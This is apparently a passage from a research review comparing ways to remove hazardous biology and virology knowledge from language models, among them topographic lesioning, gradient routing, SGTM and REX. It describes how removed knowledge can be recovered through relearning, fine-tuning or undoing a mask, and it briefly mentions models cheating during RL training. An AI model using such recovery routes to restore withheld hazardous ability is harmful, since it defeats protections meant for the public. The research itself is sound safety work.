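The clusters that researchers have found in topographic models respond to broad categories, such as concrete verbs, sentences, arithmetic or animals, whereas hazardous knowledge consists of many specific facts and procedures. One TopoLM sheet has 784 units, and one of Deeb and Roger's tests has 785 facts, so each fact can't have its own region. Researchers haven't looked for a virology cluster, and a larger model might have one, but cutting it out would remove harmless knowledge of virology along with the dangerous part.

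Some hazards also come from combining facts that are harmless separately. Methods for growing cells and for storing samples, for example, both have ordinary uses. Deleting the regions that support these methods would prevent the dangerous combination, but it would also remove useful knowledge.

Depth is another difficulty, because a capability that draws on every layer would need a cut in every layer. TopoLM has 24 separate sheets, and Binhuraib and colleagues likewise describe an organisation that develops within each layer of Topoformer. If each cut removed 2% of what remained of a neighbouring capability, 24 cuts would leave 0.98²⁴, or 62%, of it. Topo-Omni has a single sheet, but each layer still occupies its own strip, so knowledge spread over the 36 language layers would form a long band that a disc would cover badly.

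### Blocking access without removing knowledge

Silencing part of Topo-Omni's sheet would leave the weights of its transformer layers untouched. Let D be a matrix that sets the chosen sheet units to zero and leaves the others alone. The route through the sheet becomes

h → W⁺DWh

where W and W⁺ are the same matrices as before. Because the detour normally changes nothing, anyone who had the model's files could delete it and get the intact model back, with no retraining. This type of map is convenient for experiments but a poor basis for releasing a model to the public.

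Deleting units in Deb and colleagues' TopoNets would be more permanent, because it would delete the weights into and out of those units. Any related knowledge in the attention modules, which have no sheet, would remain.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, show that a network can keep a skill even after neurons are actually deleted. They trained small networks to report whether the number of ones among certain bits in a string was odd or even. Each network learned six simple versions of this task and two combined versions, each built from three of the simple ones. The researchers then removed the neurons that mattered least to one combined task, hoping to destroy the network's ability to do the other.

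After the researchers had pruned as far as they could without permanently losing the first task, 1,000 steps of retraining could often restore part of the second. That is too few steps to learn a combined task from scratch, so some of the mechanism must have survived. In some networks the two tasks were separate enough for pruning to work, but the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. A developer might therefore remove a capability cleanly from one network and fail with another trained the same way.

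*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) attributes the fragility of unlearning to shared parameters. Existing methods change weights that general capabilities also depend on, and ordinary fine-tuning then restores what they suppressed. A smooth map doesn't prevent this sharing. If a developer adds the map to a trained model, as with Topo-Omni, the knowledge is already spread across the parameters before the spatial loss is applied.

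### Places or directions?

Knowing where information can be read from a network doesn't show which weights to change to remove it permanently. In their survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information. Experiments on editing and unlearning support that caution. Hase and colleagues found that the layers where restoring activity best recovered a fact poorly predicted the layers where changing weights best altered it. Lee and colleagues found that restricting unlearning to the region known to contain the knowledge didn't reliably improve the balance between forgetting that knowledge and preserving the rest.

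A capability can also be compact without occupying a compact set of units. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, impaired chosen abilities by adding a small change to a model's weight matrices:

ΔW = (α/r) × BA

Here α sets the size of the change, and r is its rank, the number of independent directions it can use. They set r to 2. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, B and A together contain only 8,192 adjustable numbers, but their product can alter all 4.2 million weights. The change can therefore affect every unit the matrix connects, even though it uses only two directions. Cutting a disc out of a sheet of units could not reproduce it unless training had aligned those directions with patches on the sheet.

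Fu and colleagues trained each change to make right and wrong answers equally likely while affecting the model's output on ordinary text as little as possible. In a model with a billion parameters, accuracy fell by 0.20 for translation and by 0.43 for identifying the recipient in a sentence. The average score on 24 varied tasks stayed between 0.47 and 0.50, compared with 0.50 before the changes. Methods that picked out important components and added noise to them often damaged general performance much more. One lowered accuracy on the recipient task by 0.38 but also reduced the average score to 0.04.

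This is good evidence that someone can impair an ability without targeting a particular group of units, but weaker evidence that abilities are spread throughout a model. In the comparison, every method changed only ten components, and only SCALPEL's changes came from training that also protected other abilities. The losses were incomplete. Each task had only 20 to 40 test questions, so the drop for translation was at most eight answers. The main experiments did not test relearning, so the changes may have hidden the abilities rather than removed them.

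However, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, found fairly separate groups of features for individual concepts. They used sparse autoencoders to describe each layer's activity, and linked features in neighbouring layers when their activity correlated above 0.9 across a prompt. When they silenced the group for China and asked for its capital, the model's top answer changed from Beijing to Madrid. Silencing the group had removed the information about the country, but not the information that the question was about a capital.

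Swapping one country's group for another's produced the second country's answer 96% of the time, but the equivalent swap for verbs worked only 48% of the time. Silencing a group often left performance in other contexts intact. Knowledge can therefore be more separable than the broad clusters in topographic models suggest. However, the groups are defined by features rather than single units, and concept groups mostly start in the first layer and extend through later ones. Deng and colleagues changed the model's activity while it ran and didn't delete anything from its weights, so their results don't show that the knowledge would stay lost.

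### Possible repairs

One repair is to tell the spatial loss what is hazardous. A developer could reserve a region of the sheet and penalise every unit outside it for responding differently to hazardous and ordinary biology:

total loss = task loss + α × spatial loss + β × Σ (hazardous response − ordinary response)²

The sum covers the units outside the reserved region, the responses are averages over labelled text, and β sets the strength of the penalty. None of the topographic models described so far includes such a term. Adding one would remove the map's main advantage, since the developer would need labelled hazards during training. The network might also keep the penalty low by equalizing the averages while encoding the difference in patterns across many units. Once labels determine where the knowledge goes, smoothness adds little, because any fixed list of units could serve as the reserved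 region.

Sharper borders would address the tails. Increasing the weight of the existing spatial loss is unlikely to produce them, because that loss rewards gradual change. Rathi and colleagues also found that a larger weight harmed TopoLM's task performance and the development of meaningful representations.

The closest thing to a successful repair comes from Michaud and colleagues, whose networks had no map. They continued training on the task they wanted to keep and added a penalty called the group lasso:

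penalty = Σ over groups √(sum of squared weights in the group)

Each group contained the weights of one neuron, and the penalty pushed all of them to zero unless the task needed that neuron. After this training, the researchers could prune more of the network, and retraining no longer restored the unwanted task.

On a sheet, each group could be a patch of neurons instead of a single neuron. Suppose two useful neurons each have weights with a combined size of 1. Their penalty would be √2, or about 1.4, in the same patch and 2 in different patches, so training would tend to fill a few patches and empty the rest. That would create the borders that a smooth map lacks. However, Michaud and colleagues' method requires specifying what to keep and does not protect anything else. This suits a narrow tool, but the developer of a general-purpose model would have to supply examples of nearly everything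 except the hazard.

Borders can also be part of the architecture. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word through only a few of its many separate subnetworks, called experts. The effects of aphasia-like lesions were spread over many units in the ordinary model, while disturbing just a few experts in the mixture-of-experts model could produce a coherent pattern of errors. Neither model had a smooth map, so the cleaner separation probably came from the divisions between experts.

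## How do methods that assign knowledge to a removable part compare?

Methods that decide in advance which parameters will hold the target knowledge have removed it more thoroughly than cutting a region out of a smooth map probably would. However, they need far more labelled text and still damage knowledge of closely related subjects. Nobody has tried both approaches on the same model, so they can only be compared across separate experiments.

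The developer reserves some parameters before training instead of looking for a capability afterward. The developer then controls the updates so that the model learns the target knowledge in those parameters, and deletes them after training.

### Gradient routing

This line of work began with Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. A network learns by computing a gradient for each weight, which shows how a small change in that weight would affect the error, and then adjusting the weight to reduce the error. Gradient routing adds a mask that depends on the training example. In its simplest form, the update is

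new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient

A mask of 1 lets the weight learn from the example, and a mask of 0 stops the weight from learning from it. The model still uses all its units to make each prediction, so the mask only restricts where the model learns.

Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next word was "California", they blocked the gradients through all but one coordinate of the residual stream in 13 of the model's 20 layers. That coordinate became associated with California, but also with Oregon, Colorado and Texas, even though they had not blocked gradients for those words.

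They call this effect absorption. The features that the reserved part learns from the labelled examples also help to predict related text. This reduces the error on that text, so training pushes the rest of the network less strongly to learn the same thing.

Their test on virology gave a less clear result. They routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those units raised the prediction loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so the immediate damage was general. They then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary text and retrained it on two virology documents. This left the loss 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. Some virology knowledge had therefore been in the deleted units, but the difference is small.

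### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called SGTM (Selective Gradient Masking). It reserves some attention heads and feed-forward units in every layer, and treats three kinds of training text differently:

| Training text | Reserved part during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target knowledge | on | reserved part only |
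| Labelled as knowledge to keep | off | all the others |
| Unlabelled | on | all |

The middle row matters as much as the first. The rest of the network regularly has to work without the reserved part during training, so it can't come to depend on that part. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

SGTM also masks the gradients of the weights. The earlier method masked gradients at the units' activations, which blocked the learning signal to earlier layers but still let target text change some weights outside the reserved part.

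Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward units per layer. To imitate labelling mistakes, they left some of the Spanish unlabelled and measured how much of it leaked into the other weights:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens in training

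With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models. Filtering out the labelled Spanish has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

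These figures may be too favourable. Deleting units can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to Spanish words even if it still knows some Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other results but not in the leakage measurements. English and Spanish are also easier to separate than dangerous and ordinary virology.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In the more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to be removed. An automatic classifier labelled whole articles, so many articles outside the biology category still contained some biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

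The table shows performance loss in terms of computation. A figure of 38% means an ordinary model could have done as well with 38% less training.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The filters improved general knowledge (a negative penalty) because they replaced the removed articles with more training on everything else. SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than the strict filter and did much less damage to related subjects, though it damaged them far more than the weak filter did. The paper also reports a 6% general-knowledge penalty for SGTM.

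SGTM also did well on the relearning test. It took 350 steps of retraining to reach an ordinary model's performance on biology, compared with 50 for a model unlearned with RMU, 325 for the weak filter and 350 for the strict one. Those 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology, equal to about two-thirds of the biology in the whole Wikipedia dataset. When Shilov and colleagues compared models with similar general knowledge, SGTM took about as long as the weak filter. Its biology performance recovered faster at first, which suggests that part of the removal was shallow.

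However, the reserved part, 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units and one attention head per layer, learned only a little biology. SGTM had mostly kept biology out of the other weights, so even before deletion the model predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model with 85% less training. This suits a developer who wants the knowledge gone, but not one who also wants a full version for trusted users. A looser variant with 256 reserved units came closer to serving both. It predicted biology as well as an ordinary model with 30% less training before deletion, and 88% less after.

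Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for WMDP to give meaningful results. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters by adding a small removable module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. At every model size, removing a module gave results close to those of training without that subject's data. They also measured prediction loss rather than dangerous abilities, and trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes.

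### Moving knowledge out of a trained model

Both methods require training from scratch, but REX, the method in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, starts from a mixture-of-experts model that already contains the hazardous knowledge. The researchers applied it to three models, two of which have 256 experts per layer and use eight for each token.

REX counts how often the model uses each expert on text about the hazardous subject and on general text. In every layer, it copies the eight experts with the largest difference and weakens the originals by multiplying them by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7. During further training, hazardous text changes only the copies, while general text changes only the original experts and can't use the copies. The originals are therefore no longer trained on hazardous text, and their hazardous knowledge fades. Extra loss terms train the router, which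 chooses the experts, to send hazardous text to the copies and general text elsewhere. After training, the developer deletes the copies.

Deleting experts leaves much of the knowledge in the model, so REX also applies RMU to some of the remaining experts. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP, where chance is 25%. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of general instructions, without the life-science material.

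| Model version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Copies trained but not deleted | 81.8% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Copies deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Copies deleted, then cleanup | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Cleanup alone on the original | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

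Relocation and deletion removed only 35%, 33% and 16% of the original models' accuracy above chance. The choice of experts mattered, since deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2 left accuracy at 78.9%, compared with 64.3% after deleting the copies. But most of the knowledge was still in the original experts, or in parts such as attention that REX never trains.

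The paper's main result is a 48.4-point drop in accuracy on Qwen3.5. The cleaned-up model scored 32.4%, and the same model scored 80.8% after the researchers put the copies back. They conclude that the copies store the knowledge, but that can't be the whole explanation, because deleting the copies before the cleanup lowered accuracy by only 18.9 points. The copies and the remaining parameters may each hold enough to answer many of the questions. Putting the copies back may also let hazardous text bypass the experts that the cleanup scrambled.

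On Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning restored accuracy almost exactly to its level after deletion alone, so it seems to have undone the cleanup but not the deletion. On Gemma 4, accuracy recovered only part of the way to that level. The loss from deletion was therefore more durable than the loss from RMU, but much smaller.

The reported results are better when the developer puts the copies back, fine-tunes the full model and then deletes them again, which leaves accuracy on Qwen3.5 at 42.8%. This protects the developer's own fine-tuning, but someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the copies and could bring accuracy back to about 63% by fine-tuning on ordinary data. Nobody has reported a targeted relearning test of REX, such as fine-tuning on biology.

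Ablations of the training method suggest that gradient masking accounts for most of its effect. On Intern-S2, accuracy after deletion was 68.4% with masking alone and 64.3% with the full method. Removing only the extra routing losses from the full method gave 70.2%, which is worse than masking alone, so differences of this size between single runs are hard to interpret.

### Labels and the hazards they miss

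Smooth topographic maps need the fewest labels. The localizer for TopoLM's language clusters used 320 short items, whereas REX trained on up to 164 million tokens of text about the hazardous subject. REX and localizers can both start after a new hazard is discovered, but SGTM needs its labels before the main training run.

Accurate labels are also hard to get. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that finds 98% of the relevant documents but is right about only 44% of those it flags. If SGTM used these labels, the model would store what it learned from the other 56%, which are harmless, in the reserved part, and deleting that part would remove this knowledge too.

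Absorption helps remove knowledge from documents that a classifier misses. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their data, deleting a module left the model predicting the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training. With filtering, the figure was 85%. Nobody has tested whether cutting a region out of a smooth map would also remove knowledge from unlabelled documents.

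Most of these tests hid labels at random, so the labelled examples covered the same topics as the unlabelled ones. In practice, labels are more likely to miss whole topics that nobody thought of. The California and virology results are more relevant because the effect extended beyond the narrow set of labels. When Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed words out of the measurement, the loss on virology text was still 0.17 above its original level. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, found that unflagged forms of cheating disappeared along with flagged ones in models with up to 8 billion parameters, or 32 billion in a fine-tuning version. These results don't guarantee that knowledge of a pathogen missing from the labels would end up in the reserved part.

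### Completeness and collateral damage

SGTM is clearly better at removing knowledge completely, because training prepares the rest of the network for the deletion. Topo-Omni and the ITN are not trained this way, and the ITN's deficits were graded partly because its face units also helped with other images.

The advantage is less clear for collateral damage. With REX, accuracy on ten biology and health subjects in a general exam fell from 86.9% to 66.9% on Qwen3.5, while accuracy on all other subjects fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. On Intern-S2, accuracy on the biology and health subjects was 85.8% after the cleanup alone but 68.2% after the full method, so the more durable removal also removed much more ordinary biology knowledge. Lesioning a region of a smooth topographic map would probably cause similar collateral damage.

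Better training can reduce these losses but probably not eliminate them, because dangerous and ordinary biology overlap. If two abilities depend on the same knowledge, a model has to store that knowledge either in the reserved part, where deleting it harms the useful ability, or outside it, where the dangerous ability partly survives deletion. Roland and colleagues warn that capabilities that overlap substantially may be impossible to separate cleanly with any method.

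### Could a spatial loss help?

Nobody appears to have published a method that combines a spatial loss with gradient masking. One could reserve a patch of the sheet for hazardous knowledge, mask the updates as SGTM does, and train the whole sheet to be smooth. Related but unlabelled features might then form near the patch, where a slightly wider cut would remove them.

However, the two methods would partly conflict, because the spatial loss would push units just outside the patch to respond to hazardous text too. The developer would have to mask the gradients of the spatial loss as well, and even then unlabelled text would have the same effect. Leaving out comparisons across the patch's border would prevent this, but the map would then no longer draw related features towards the patch. Smoothness inside the patch would achieve little, because the developer deletes the whole patch.

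Existing evidence suggests any benefit would be small. In the vision transformers of Ranka and colleagues, even the strongest spatial penalty barely clustered the units for a category. Roland and colleagues also cite an experiment by Golechha and colleagues in which a loss that rewards separate clusters of units made the circuits for individual tasks smaller but did not make the clusters more specialised.

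The English and Spanish stories would allow a test that takes little compute. Researchers could train SGTM with and without a spatial loss, hide the labels of some Spanish topics entirely, and measure how much Spanish survives deletion. They should also compare a reserved patch with an equal number of reserved units scattered over the same smooth sheet. If less Spanish survived deletion of the patch, then placing the reserved units together would help contain Spanish beyond what the mask achieves alone.
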